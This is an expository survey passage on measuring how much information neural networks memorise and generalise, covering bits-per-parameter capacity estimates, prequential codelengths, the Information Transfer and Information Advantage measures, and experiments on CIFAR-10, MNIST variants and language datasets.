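An experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests how shrinking the weights might reduce the count. They attached an adapter to a frozen random network whose outputs were so small that no token could receive a probability above about 2%. The adapter stored 0.71 bits per parameter, which rose to 3.23 after they added one trainable number that scaled the outputs. Stored information shortens the codelength only if the network predicts confidently, and strong weight decay may have prevented confident predictions in the grokking study.

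Training time matters too. Song and Ye allowed at most 5,000 passes through the data and stopped earlier if the loss no longer improved. In the experiments on random sequences, a million steps would have trained the 6.86-million-parameter model on each of 35,000 sequences about 58,000 times. But training time alone is unlikely to explain the gap. When Tan and colleagues trained all the weights of their model for 256,000 steps instead of 16,000, the figure rose by 30%, from 3.04 to 3.95 bits.

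Small models do not necessarily store so little. Basareh and colleagues fitted 1,560 facts into a network with about 6,800 parameters, or 2.06 bits per parameter. That network is within the size range of the grokking study, and it also had to recall a single answer per example. It had no dropout, and its weight decay was tuned for memorising. Regularisation therefore looks like the main cause of the gap between the two studies. The evidence is indirect, because the studies also used different inputs and architectures, and Song and Ye did not repeat the capacity test with weaker regularisation.

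Nguyen and colleagues also found a low capacity, between 0.5 and 1 bit per parameter. The frequencies of their random sequences followed Zipf's law, so the rarest appeared only about 40 times in 200,000 training steps, and the loss was still falling slowly when training ended. They counted all 100 bits of a sequence as memorised if the model predicted at least 90% of its digits correctly, and none otherwise.

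Repetition also affects how much factual information models store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training and 1 bit per parameter when each appeared 100 times. The table compares the estimates.

| Study | Data | Training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 1 million steps | 3.5–3.6 |
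| Tan and colleagues, all weights | Random token sequences | 16,000 to 256,000 steps | 3.04–3.95 |
| Basareh and colleagues, 1,560 facts or more | Random facts | Up to 40,000 presentations | 2.04–2.19 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in invented biographies | 1,000 presentations | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in invented biographies | 100 presentations | 1 |
| Song and Ye | One random label per example | Up to 5,000 passes, strong regularisation | 0.785 |
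| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary sequences | 80,000 or 200,000 steps | 0.5–1 |

The figures also depend on which parameters one counts. Basareh and colleagues gave every person, place or other entity in their facts its own row of weights in an embedding table, so the table grew with the dataset. In their largest experiment, the table held 99% of the weights. The network stored 2.18 bits per parameter counting the table and 151.6 without it.

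### Facts that are memorised and useful

Allen-Zhu and Li studied facts made up of a name, an attribute and a value, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). They invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender, almost all chosen at random. These details amount to about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. They trained models on short biographies that stated the details in varied sentences. To measure the stored knowledge, they counted the loss only on the words that stated a fact, because predicting the rest of a sentence requires no knowledge of the person.

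The figure of 2 bits per parameter held for networks of different sizes and shapes. Rounding each weight to 8 bits did not lower it, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. The model with 6.86 million parameters could hold 13.7 million bits, or the details of about 288,000 people, not counting the space needed for their names.

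Junk text in the training data can sharply reduce how much useful knowledge a model stores. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a special token before every useful passage raised this to half.

A model has to memorise facts like these because it cannot work out the capital of the United States from the capitals of other countries. But it can use the facts outside the sentences it learned them from. Allen-Zhu and Li report that models can answer direct questions about a person's birthday and, after further training, compare the birthdays of two people.

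Whether such a fact counts as generalisable information depends on the new examples, as with the rare bird's label. A birth city chosen from 200 possibilities carries 7.6 bits. A model that has stored the city can save up to 7.6 bits when the city first comes up in new sentences about the same people. With the same training set and weights, the model saves nothing if the new examples are about other people.

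The method of Morris and colleagues has the same issue, because its results depend on the choice of reference model, R. A network's ability to name the capital of the United States counts as generalisation if R learned the capital from the web, and as unintended memorisation if R captures only English grammar.

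## How does Information Transfer isolate what generalises?

The difference K(D*) − K(D*|M) compares two descriptions of the same fresh labels: the shortest one for someone who starts with nothing, and the shortest one for someone who already has the trained network M. Xiao Zhang and colleagues substitute a prequential codelength for each. They take a coding set of k labelled examples that M did not train on and encode its labels twice. One run starts from the initial network, with weights θ₀, and the other starts from M. Information Transfer is the saving:

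L_IT = (prequential codelength of the k labels, starting from θ₀) − (prequential codelength of the same labels, starting from M)

Suppose the coding set contains 1,000 photographs in ten classes. The initial network begins by guessing, learns as the labels arrive, and needs 900 bits to encode them all. The trained network needs 150 bits, so L_IT is 750 bits. Randomness that no network could predict adds about the same number of bits to both runs, so it cancels out.

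For the earlier network that memorised 1,000 random labels, each run over 1,000 new photographs with random labels takes about 3,322 bits, so L_IT is about zero, although the prequential regret was 3,320 bits. L_IT can also be negative. For example, if M is overconfident and uses 5.86 bits instead of 3.32 on each of the first 20 labels before further training corrects it, its codelength is 51 bits longer than the initial network's.

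Both networks keep learning during the encoding, because someone who has M may do anything with it, including training it further. Suppose M learned the ten classes under a different numbering, so that its output for cats now stands for ships. M would get almost every label wrong if its weights were frozen, but with further training it needs only a few examples of each class to learn the new numbering. What it had already learned about the photographs still shortens the message.

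### The role of k

The table splits the 900 and 150 bits of the example into stretches of the coding set.

| Labels in the coding set | Bits, starting from θ₀ | Bits, starting from M | L_IT so far (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 33 | 2 | 31 |
| 11–100 | 207 | 14 | 224 |
| 101–400 | 345 | 46 | 523 |
| 401–1,000 | 315 | 88 | 750 |

The same two networks have an L_IT of 31 bits at k = 10 and 750 bits at k = 1,000, so an L_IT value is hard to interpret without knowing k.

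At k = 1, neither network has learned anything from the coding set when it makes its only prediction. The expected L_IT is then the initial network's validation loss minus the trained network's, which here is about 3.32 − 0.16 = 3.16 bits. This is an ordinary measure of performance that doesn't account for how easily the initial network could have learned to match the trained one.

Each further label adds the gap between the two networks' validation losses after training on the coding examples so far. L_IT is therefore the area between their learning curves. A pattern adds little to this area if the initial network can learn it from ten examples, and a lot if it needs thousands. Zhang and colleagues plotted two such curves for CIFAR-10, one of them for a network that had already trained on part of the task. Both networks reached roughly the same loss, but the pretrained network's codelength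 was 3,070 nats shorter.

### An upper limit

The area between the curves has a limit, because M can contain only what it learned from its n training examples. Suppose that starting from M is like starting n examples further along the initial network's own learning curve. With n = 5,000 and k = 1,000, L_IT is then the code length of labels 1 to 1,000 on that curve minus the code length of labels 5,001 to 6,000. Adding the code length of labels 1,001 to 5,000 to both leaves the difference unchanged, so L_IT also equals the code length of labels 1 to 5,000 minus that of labels 1,001 to 6,000. If these code lengths are 1,800 and 1,050 bits, the result is again 750 bits.

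As k grows, the 5,000 labels in the subtracted part move further along the curve, and their codelength falls towards its value under an ideal model. If that value is 0.1 bits per label, or 500 bits in total, L_IT approaches 1,800 − 500 = 1,300 bits. This limit is called surplus description length, and it equals the prequential codelength of the training labels minus their codelength under the ideal model.

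Zhang and colleagues prove this limit without assuming such a regular curve. P(D) and P(D*) are the prequential codelengths of the training set and the coding set when coding starts from θ₀, and P_M(D*) is the prequential codelength of the coding set when it starts from M. O(D) is the codelength of the training labels under the ideal model, the best the architecture can represent. The coding set is very large.

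1. Starting from θ₀, encode D* and then D. By the time the network reaches D, it has converged to the ideal model, so the total is P(D*) + O(D).
2. The order of coding does not matter, so encoding D and then D* gives the same total.
3. Encoding D takes P(D) bits. The network has then learned what M learned, so encoding D* takes at most P_M(D*) more bits.
4. Therefore P(D*) + O(D) ≤ P(D) + P_M(D*). Rearranging gives L_IT = P(D*) − P_M(D*) ≤ P(D) − O(D).

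The proof assumes that training converges to the ideal model and that the order of coding does not matter. Real networks satisfy neither assumption exactly, but the inequality still holds on average without them. If D and D* are random samples from the same task, swapping them cannot change the expected total. No trained network can encode fresh labels in fewer bits, on average, than the best model in its family, so the total in step 1 is at least P(D*) + O(D) even before training converges. The limit therefore holds on average for every k.

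Step 3 also requires, though the proof doesn't state it, that M be no better than the network the coding procedure would have produced from D. If someone tuned M more carefully or trained it on extra data, its L_IT could exceed the limit. The swapping argument also fails when D and D* come from different tasks, although Zhang and colleagues use L_IT in that case too.

Zhang and colleagues prove the same upper limit for K(M) − K(M|D*), the quantity that L_IT is meant to estimate. The proof assumes that even an infinite sample reveals nothing more about M than the ideal model does, which is doubtful if the architecture cannot represent the true probabilities. L_IT and the quantity it estimates can also share an upper limit without being equal, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the approximation is hard to guarantee in theory.

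### When more coding examples lower L_IT

Zhang and colleagues also state that L_IT always grows with k. This is true only if, after any number of coding examples, the network that started from M predicts at least as well as the one that started from θ₀.

Earlier training sometimes makes a network generalise worse after further training. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on half of a CIFAR-10 training set and then on all of it. It reached 74.4% accuracy on held-out images, while a network trained on all the data from scratch reached 78.0%, although such pairs of networks fit their training data about equally well.

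That comparison differs from L_IT because the fresh network also saw the first half of the data. In another experiment, Ash and Adams trained a ResNet on one dataset, then trained it and a fresh network on equal amounts of a second dataset, and varied that amount. As in L_IT, both networks trained only on new examples at this stage. The pretrained network usually did better when the second dataset was small. The fresh network often overtook it as the amount grew, and was sometimes ahead from the beginning when the datasets were dissimilar.

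Beyond such a crossover, every additional coding example lowers L_IT. If the network that started from M ends up needing 0.02 bits more per label, L_IT falls by 20 bits for every further 1,000 labels and eventually becomes negative. L_IT would then no longer approach a fixed value as k grows, though it would stay within the upper limit. The crossover points in these experiments depended on the architecture and the data, and Ash and Adams conclude that they are hard to predict.

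Ash and Adams also found a remedy, which is to shrink all the weights towards zero and add a little noise before the second round of training. These networks did at least as well as the better of the two alternatives. Applying this step to M before the coding run might keep L_IT growing. However, shrinking the weights makes predictions less confident, so the first few labels would take more bits to encode.

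### Computing it in blocks

An exact prequential code would require retraining the network after every label. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adapting the block-wise method of Blier and Ollivier. The procedure is as follows:

1. Set aside k labelled examples that M did not train on. Zhang and colleagues use k = 5,000 for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST and its variants, and k = 10,000 for other datasets.
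2. Divide them into consecutive blocks, each 1.5 times as large as the one before.
3. Start from θ₀ and train the network on all the blocks encoded so far. Stop when its loss on a separate validation set no longer improves.
4. Encode the next block with this network and add up −log p for the true labels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, retraining each time on the larger set, until all k labels are encoded.
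6. Do the same starting from M, and subtract the second total from the first.

If the first block has ten labels, 5,000 labels divide into about 14 blocks. The training sets in one run contain roughly 10,000 examples in total, compared with about 12.5 million if the network retrained after every label. Blocks that double in size, as in Blier and Ollivier's experiments, would halve the work.

Coding the labels in blocks makes the codelengths too long, because the network predicts the later labels in a block before it has learned from the earlier ones. The size of the error depends on the shape of the learning curve. If the excess loss over the ideal model falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples, blocks that grow by a factor of 1.5 overstate the total excess by about 23%, and blocks that double overstate it by about 44%. Growing blocks keep the error tolerable because the loss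 changes more slowly as examples accumulate. But the learning curve from θ₀ is usually steeper than the one from M, so the blocks lengthen the codelength from θ₀ more and tend to inflate L_IT.

Blier and Ollivier's algorithm encodes the first block as if all classes were equally likely. Doing so in both runs would remove the block from L_IT, along with everything M can predict before it sees a coding example. In Yang and colleagues' version, the starting network encodes the first block, which agrees with the formula for k = 1. Blier and Ollivier's printed formula, which Zhang and colleagues repeat, includes both encodings and so counts almost the whole block twice, but the uniform part cancels in L_IT and leaves the correct amount. A first block of ten labels in ten classes can change the result by only about 33 bits.

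Early stopping is a more serious departure from a true code. The receiver would need the labels of the validation set to know when to stop, and the codelength doesn't include them. Bornschein and colleagues avoid a similar problem in their block-wise runs by setting aside a tenth of the labels already sent and using them to adjust the network's confidence.

### Cheaper and more accurate estimates

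Bornschein and colleagues compared the block-wise method with alternatives that train continuously. They ran each method 250 times with random settings, or 100 times on ImageNet, and counted the arithmetic operations in each run. Continuous training with replay of earlier examples gave the shortest codelengths across a wide range of computing budgets.

The exception was CIFAR-100 with the largest budgets, where retraining from scratch at each block did better. Bornschein and colleagues suspect the effect that Ash and Adams described, since a continuously trained network is never reinitialised. They noticed weaker signs of it on other datasets.

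Two techniques made continuous training more practical. Forward calibration uses each new batch of labels first to add to the codelength, then to adjust a single number that controls how confident the predictions are, and only then to train the weights. Replay streams revisit old examples without holding the whole dataset in memory. Several pointers read through the stored data in order, and each jumps back to the beginning at random. The table shows codelengths in k-nats with forward calibration, label smoothing (which discourages extreme probabilities) and weight standardisation (which rescales the weights within each layer).

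| Technique added | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 103.4 | 2,330 |
| Forward calibration | 31.8 | 100.7 | 2,270 |
| Label smoothing | 32.1 | 102.8 | 2,280 |
| Weight standardisation | 26.4 | 93.1 | – |
| All of those tested | 23.3 | 89.1 | 2,210 |

Shorter codelengths are better estimates of K(D*) and K(D*|M), but they do not necessarily make their difference, L_IT, more accurate. If a new technique reduces the codelength by 200 bits for the run from θ₀ and by 20 bits for the run from M, L_IT falls by 180 bits, and we cannot tell from the codelengths whether the old or new value is closer to K(D*) − K(D*|M). The two runs must at least use the same method.

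Block-wise estimation is still used. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* uses it, with exponentially growing blocks, to estimate how many bits a network needs to learn to classify digits by shape, colour or a small watermark. The estimates predicted the training-set size at which networks would switch from relying on one of these features to another, with a correlation of 0.976 between predicted and observed sizes. The errors from using blocks were therefore small enough for this purpose.

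For models that see each example once, Finzi and colleagues estimate the information in a network from a single training run. This prequential estimate is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. They compared it with requential coding, a more rigorous method that encodes a network through synthetic examples from a teacher model. The prequential estimate was typically larger, but the two correlated well, particularly among similar datasets. This supports using prequential estimates to rank datasets more than to measure exact numbers of bits.

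Transformers can require even less compute, because they can learn from examples in their input without changing their weights. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) shows that the resulting learning curve is itself a prequential codelength, and that a transformer produces the whole curve in one pass over the text. This codelength describes learning within the input, which may differ from what the same model would learn by training.

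### Tests of the measure

Zhang and colleagues tested L_IT on text generated by two-word models, which choose each word using only the word before it. They controlled how much there was to learn by varying the number of independently chosen word pairs in the model. They then trained LSTMs, an older type of language network, to convergence on each text. L_IT rose roughly in proportion to the amount of information in the generating model, with a correlation of about 0.98.

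This is the most direct evidence that L_IT tracks generalisable information, because the true amount was known. But the correlation doesn't show that L_IT has the right scale, since it would be perfect even if L_IT were always half the true number of bits. The patterns were also all of one kind, whereas real data mixes patterns that networks learn at very different speeds.

Networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with random labels have near-zero L_IT, but this is weaker evidence. If the coding set comes from the same task, its labels are random too, so no network can save any bits on average. The result then mainly shows that memorising did not make the network much worse at the start of the coding run.

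A coding set with true labels might give a different result. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained networks on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 other images. In one setup, these networks learned the second set faster than networks trained from scratch, whether its labels were true or random. With a different scale of initial weights and a different number of random classes, they learned it more slowly.

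Maennel and colleagues trace the gain to the images themselves. During training, the first layer's weights come to reflect the main ways in which small image patches vary, even when the labels are random. When the researchers drew new first-layer weights at random with the same statistics, a small network regained almost all of the speed-up. They attribute the slower learning to later layers, where many units had become so specialised that they stopped responding to new images.

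Structure in image patches recurs in new photographs, so it is generalisable, and a positive L_IT on true labels would be correct. It is uncertain whether L_IT would be positive, because Maennel and colleagues measured how fast the networks fitted their new training data, not how well they predicted unseen labels. The pretrained networks also had lower final test accuracy on true labels in both setups. Whether L_IT is near zero for random labels therefore depends on the coding set's labels as well as on M.

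Zhang and colleagues also measured how L_IT changes with the number of training examples, n. On several datasets it rose slowly at first, then grew roughly in proportion to log n, and finally levelled off. Classical theory predicts that the codelength of simple models grows logarithmically, so they take the similarity as a sign that L_IT behaves like a model's codelength. They think L_IT levels off because the networks are close to converging and gain nothing new from more data.

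The choice of k could also produce that plateau. Suppose again that M continues along the initial network's learning curve, and that the excess loss after i examples is c/i for some constant c. Summing the gaps gives

L_IT ≈ c · ln(nk / (n + k)) + constant

This grows like log n when n is much smaller than k and stops growing when n is much larger. With k = 5,000, raising n from 50 to 500 adds 2.2c, from 500 to 5,000 adds 1.7c, and from 5,000 to 50,000 adds 0.6c. The curve flattens because a coding set of 5,000 labels leaves little more code length to save, even though the network learns as steadily as before. Repeating the measurement with a larger k would show how much of the plateau comes from the coding set.

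### What the number depends on

Zhang and colleagues note that the absolute value of L_IT depends on k, and they compare models and datasets only at a fixed k. Even at a fixed k, L_IT measures only what M has gained since the initial model θ₀. If θ₀ was already trained on the task, L_IT can be close to zero for a network that performs the task very well.

L_IT also depends on the architecture. Suppose a second architecture also needs 150 bits after training, but learns faster from a fresh start and needs only 600 bits instead of 900. Its L_IT is 450 bits instead of 750, although its trained network predicts just as well. The second architecture has less to learn from data because it has some of the relevant knowledge built in. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* similarly notes that learning algorithms can contain any amount of prior knowledge about a task.

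Changing the training procedure alone can have a large effect. In Bornschein and colleagues' experiments, weight standardisation shortened the codelength of the CIFAR-10 labels by 18%. Blier and Ollivier trained one architecture on the same dataset with and without data augmentation and batch normalisation, and found a clear difference between the two runs. Donoway and colleagues accordingly describe the information in their prequential measure as "algorithm-dependent".

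The sender and receiver agree on all of these choices beforehand. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) recommends counting the length of that agreement, written as a program, when comparing very different learners. Otherwise, someone could shorten the codelength by writing facts about the labels into the program, whose length would not be counted.

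## What can the measure reveal about a dataset?

If the architecture, initial weights, training procedure and k stay fixed and only the data changes, L_IT can be used to compare datasets. Zhang and colleagues use it this way, treating the information that a fixed learner gains from a dataset as a measure of the dataset.

### From the network to the data

A network cannot learn more about a task than its training data contains, so the generalisable information it gains in training is a lower bound on the generalisable information in the dataset. Another learner might extract more. For example, if colour alone determines the label, a network that receives only black-and-white copies of the images learns nothing. The bound applies to the true amount of information in the network. L_IT only estimates that amount, and coding in blocks tends to make the estimate too high.

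Such errors matter less for ranking datasets if they affect every dataset similarly. Finzi and colleagues recommend estimating their measure, epiplexity, with prequential estimates for crude rankings and requential coding for accurate values. Requential coding is typically two to ten times slower.

Donoway and colleagues describe the full prequential codelength of the labels as the information content of a dataset relative to a learning algorithm. That total includes noise, so it is large even for random labels. In *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019) call random labels "a complex memorization task, but a trivial learning task".

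Achille and colleagues also show that a dataset can contain less structure than one of its parts. In a concrete version of their example, someone labels the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at random and then keeps only the roughly 5,000 whose labels happen to be correct. A network can learn the ten classes from these images, although the full set contains no pattern connecting images to labels.

*The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) measures a dataset's complexity by combining all its images into one PNG file and calculating the compression ratio. By this measure, MNIST is simple and Food-101, a set of food photographs, is complex. The ratio depends only on the pixels, so randomising MNIST's labels would leave it unchanged but would reduce L_IT to about zero.

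### Digits, characters and clothes

Zhang and colleagues compared MNIST with several datasets of similar small images. L_IT was much higher for KMNIST, which contains ten Japanese characters, than for the digits in MNIST or in EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters. They attribute the difference to the more complex shapes of the Japanese characters. The number of classes cannot explain it, because KMNIST and MNIST both have ten.

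L_IT was higher still for a version of EMNIST with 47 classes, described in the paper as upper- and lower-case letters. The larger number of classes may account for part of the increase, because encoding a label by random guessing takes 5.6 bits with 47 classes and 3.3 bits with ten.

They then repeated the measurements with a network already trained on MNIST as the initial model, so that L_IT measured only what each dataset added to what the network had learned from MNIST. EMNIST digits, which differ from MNIST mainly in how the images were prepared, added little. A copy of MNIST with permuted labels, in which, for instance, every 3 is called a 7, also added little, because the network already distinguished the ten shapes and had to learn only their new names.

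The Japanese characters, the letters and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images in ten classes) all added much more. However, learning MNIST first reduced L_IT considerably for the characters and letters, and less for the clothes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that handwritten symbols share patterns, such as pen strokes, that are of little use for recognising a shirt.

These comparisons use one type of network, a ResNet, listed as ResNet-18 in the paper's main text and ResNet-56 in its appendix. A different architecture could change the amounts and perhaps the order.

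### Dividing CIFAR-10 into parts

CIFAR-10 has four classes of vehicle and six of animal. Zhang and colleagues split it into three smaller tasks: telling the vehicles apart, telling the animals apart, and deciding whether an image shows a vehicle or an animal. Together, the answers determine which of the ten classes an image belongs to.

L_IT was measured in k-nats for each task, with a fresh network and with networks that had already been trained on other tasks.

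| Task measured | Fresh network | After vehicles | After animals | After vehicle-or-animal | After vehicles, then animals | After animals, then vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 1.07 | – | 0.54 | – | 0.48 | – |
| Animals | 2.18 | 1.45 | – | – | – | 0.80 |
| Vehicle-or-animal | 0.82 | – | – | – | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| All ten classes | 3.53 | 2.23 | 1.13 | 2.46 | 1.11 | 1.34 |

A fresh network gained about twice as much information from the animals as from the vehicles. The animals have six classes and the vehicles have four, but this explains only part of the difference, since guessing among six classes takes only 29% more bits per label than guessing among four.

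Learning the animals first reduced a network's gain from the vehicles to 0.54 k-nats, down from 1.07. A network that learned the vehicles and then the animals gained another 0.48 k-nats when it returned to the vehicles, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as the amount it had forgotten.

### Do the parts add up?

If L_IT measures an amount of information, learning CIFAR-10 in stages should give the same total as learning it all at once. The theory of Achille and colleagues predicts the same. They measure the distance from one task to another by how much must be added to an ideal model of the first to get a model of the second. For large datasets, this distance equals the complexity of the two tasks combined minus the complexity of the first, up to a constant.

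In the combined dataset, every input has a mark that identifies its task. CIFAR-10 images have no such mark, so a network must also learn to tell vehicles from animals.

Zhang and colleagues list seven relations that should hold approximately and conclude that the information always adds up to roughly the same total. The table compares each relation with their measurements.

| What the relation compares | Sum of parts (k-nats) | Expected value | Difference |
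|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, then all ten classes | 1.07 + 2.23 = 3.30 | 3.53 | −0.23 |
| Animals, then all ten classes | 2.18 + 1.13 = 3.31 | 3.53 | −0.22 |
| Vehicle-or-animal, then all ten classes | 0.82 + 2.46 = 3.28 | 3.53 | −0.25 |
| From vehicles to all ten classes by way of animals, minus relearning vehicles | 1.45 + 1.11 − 0.48 = 2.08 | 2.23 | −0.15 |
| From animals to all ten classes by way of vehicles, minus relearning animals | 0.54 + 1.34 − 0.80 = 1.08 | 1.13 | −0.05 |
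| All ten classes after vehicles and animals, minus relearning vehicles, against vehicle-or-animal | 1.11 − 0.48 = 0.63 | 0.40 | +0.23 |
| All ten classes after animals and vehicles, minus relearning animals, against vehicle-or-animal | 1.34 − 0.80 = 0.54 | 0.35 | +0.19 |

The first five sums are within about 7% of the expected values, but the last two are more than 50% too high. None of the differences exceeds 0.25 k-nats. An error that large would be small relative to a total of 3.53 k-nats, but more than half of a quantity such as 0.40 k-nats.

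The three two-stage sums are also weaker evidence than they appear, because all three are compared with the same value, 3.53. If that value were 0.2 k-nats too high, all three sums would fall short, as they do. The published table gives one value per measurement, without error bars, so it is unclear how much of the mismatch is due to chance.

The last two relations may also fail for a systematic reason. A network that has learned vehicles and then animals must connect both sets of classes to a single ten-class output. The calculation subtracts only the information the network absorbs in relearning the vehicles, so any information it absorbs in reconnecting the animals would remain in the 0.63 k-nats. Zhang and colleagues do not test this.

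### What the Venn diagram can show

Zhang and colleagues draw the three tasks as overlapping regions of a Venn diagram. The overlap between vehicles and animals is the information that the two tasks share, and there are two ways to calculate it:

- Learning the animals first reduces the gain from the vehicles by 1.07 − 0.54 = 0.53 k-nats.
- Learning the vehicles first reduces the gain from the animals by 2.18 − 1.45 = 0.73 k-nats.

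For Kolmogorov complexity, the shared information would be the same whichever task came first, apart from a small correction, although the new information in the second task could differ. Zhang and colleagues report that about a quarter of the information used to classify animals is shared with vehicles. This matches the lower figure, which is 24% of 2.18, while the higher figure is 33%.

Both figures could be too low. Achille and colleagues point out that two tasks may be close in theory even though training on one does not lead a network to a good solution for the other. If a network fails to reuse something it has learned, the measurement counts it as new.

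The vehicle-or-animal task causes a larger problem, because two ways of calculating how much it adds to the other two tasks disagree. When a network learned it last, it added 0.40 or 0.35 k-nats, depending on the order of the other two. Subtraction gives a higher figure. Vehicles and animals together provide 1.07 + 1.45 = 2.52 k-nats, which leaves 3.53 − 2.52 = 1.01 k-nats for the rest of the information in CIFAR-10. That is more than the 0.82 k-nats measured for the whole vehicle-or-animal task. With the animals first, the remainder is 0.81 k-nats, which would mean that the task has almost no overlap with the other two.

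Therefore, no set of areas can match all the measurements. The diagram reliably shows that the animals account for more information than the vehicles and that the two overlap, but the sizes of the smaller regions are too uncertain to interpret.

### Testing one feature at a time

L_IT does not identify which properties of the inputs make the labels predictable. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, test such properties separately. They encode the labels once using the ordinary inputs and once using the inputs plus an extra feature, and call the feature helpful if it shortens the code:

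codelength(labels | inputs, feature) < codelength(labels | inputs)

To test a feature that the inputs already contain, they remove it and measure how much longer the code becomes.

For most of their language datasets, Perez and colleagues split up to 10,000 examples into nine blocks, the first with 64 labels. They trained ten models, from a simple word-based classifier to large pretrained transformers, and encoded each later block with whichever model gave the shortest code. Telling the receiver which model to use adds log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits per block. They chose the training settings and stopping times using a tenth of the labels already sent, so the receiver could reproduce every step. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

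One experiment measured the value of word order. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the label states whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. The code for the labels was 75% as long as a baseline code based only on how common each label is when the words were shuffled, and 50% as long when they were in their normal order. If the three labels are equally common, the baseline code for 10,000 of them takes about 15,800 bits, so word order saves about 4,000 bits. In CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English, the models could not compress the labels without word order.

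Earlier studies had concluded that leading models do not use word order on such tasks. Those studies shuffled the words only after training, so they tested how existing models respond to unfamiliar text. Perez and colleagues trained new models on the shuffled sentences, which better tests how much the labels depend on word order.

Codelengths can also reveal benefits that final scores don't show. HotpotQA's questions are meant to require information from two Wikipedia paragraphs, and researchers disagreed about whether breaking the questions into simpler ones helped. Perez and colleagues found that marking the paragraphs that answer the simpler questions shortened the code. For a pretrained model, the benefit grew and then shrank as training data increased, so a comparison of fully trained models would understate it.

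A feature that shortens the code is not always useful in practice. In another experiment, adding human-written explanations of the correct answers greatly shortened the code. But such an explanation can give the answer away, and a model working on new examples would have to produce the explanation itself. Perez and colleagues also interpret only differences between codelengths from the same learner.

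### The price of a feature

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, the price of a feature is the number of bits that a network needs to learn it. The task is to decide whether a coloured, watermarked digit is smaller or greater than 5. To find the price of colour, the researchers shuffle the other features so that only colour predicts the label. They then add up the extra bits that a network needs before its loss levels off. The total cost of using a feature to encode N labels is

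price of the feature + N × remaining bits per label

Suppose that colour takes 200 bits to learn and leaves 0.6 bits per label, while shape takes 2,000 bits and leaves 0.1. Colour gives the shorter total below 1,800 / 0.5 = 3,600 labels, and shape does above that. The study uses such crossover points to predict when networks will switch features.

More data can make a network use a less reliable feature. In some experiments, the watermarks predicted the labels better than the digit shapes did, but only within the training environments, and they took more bits to learn. Networks relied most on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks when they had more data.

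The calculation assumes that a network uses one feature at a time, but the trained networks shifted gradually from one to another. The formula for the information needed to learn a feature is also the formula for prequential regret, so memorised labels could make that amount appear larger than it is.

In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) use codelengths to study whether product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, have become more informative to AI agents. They used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to simulate an agent's decisions about listings. They then trained a smaller language model to predict these decisions, once with the listing's text and once without it. The usable information in the text is the amount by which it reduces the average codelength on held-out listings. This amount was 0.143 bits per listing higher after the release of ChatGPT than before, which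 is over 40% of the largest possible increase. The increase also appeared with other prompts and model families, but a study with human participants found little or no change in the information people could use.

Unlike L_IT, usable information does not reflect how many examples a network needs before it predicts well.

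## What can the measure reveal about a trained model?

L_IT compares a trained network with its own starting point. To compare two trained networks, Zhang and colleagues subtract one prequential codelength from another. They call the difference Information Advantage:

L_IA(M, M_r) = (prequential codelength of k labels, starting from M_r) − (prequential codelength of the same labels, starting from M)

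The researcher chooses the reference model M_r. If the labels take 2,000 nats to encode starting from M_r and 1,400 nats starting from M, then M's advantage, L_IA, is 600 nats. A negative value means that the labels take fewer nats starting from M_r. If M_r is the initial network θ₀, L_IA equals L_IT.

Zhang and colleagues also write L_IA as L_IT(M) − L_IT(M_r). This matches the direct comparison of codelengths only if both networks started from the same θ₀, whose codelength then cancels out. For networks with different architectures, only the direct comparison is usable. It reflects both what M learned earlier and how quickly M's architecture learns.

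### Speed of learning

A test score after a fixed amount of training is only one point on the learning curve. *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2019) describes two imaginary models. One reaches 90% accuracy after 100 examples and then stops improving, while the other needs a million examples to reach 90% and levels off at 92%. The second model has the higher final score, although the first evidently started with much more useful knowledge.

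A codelength sums the losses along the whole curve, so it reflects the first model's head start. With a coding set of 10,000 labels, the first model would have a far shorter code. With many millions of labels, the second model's better final accuracy could outweigh its slow start, so the comparison still depends on k.

Yogatama and colleagues measured this effect on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. They took BERT, a language model pretrained on unlabelled text, and first trained one copy on other question-answering and language tasks. After training on SQuAD, the two copies scored almost the same, 86.5 and 87.1 out of 100, but the codelength was 102.4 kilobits for ordinary BERT and 31.7 for the copy with extra training.

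Part of this gap comes from the coding method. Ordinary BERT had an untrained output layer, so the researchers encoded the first 10,000 answers as if every answer were equally likely. The other copy already had a trained output layer and scored 62.9 before it was trained on any SQuAD examples. Some of its advantage therefore came from having already learned what a question-answering task requires.

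### Pretrained models of 2020

Zhang and colleagues used L_IA to compare image and language models current in 2020. For the image models, the new task was CIFAR-10, the coding set had 5,000 labels, and the reference model was AlexNet. "Distorted CIFAR" in the table is a version of CIFAR-10 with altered colours.

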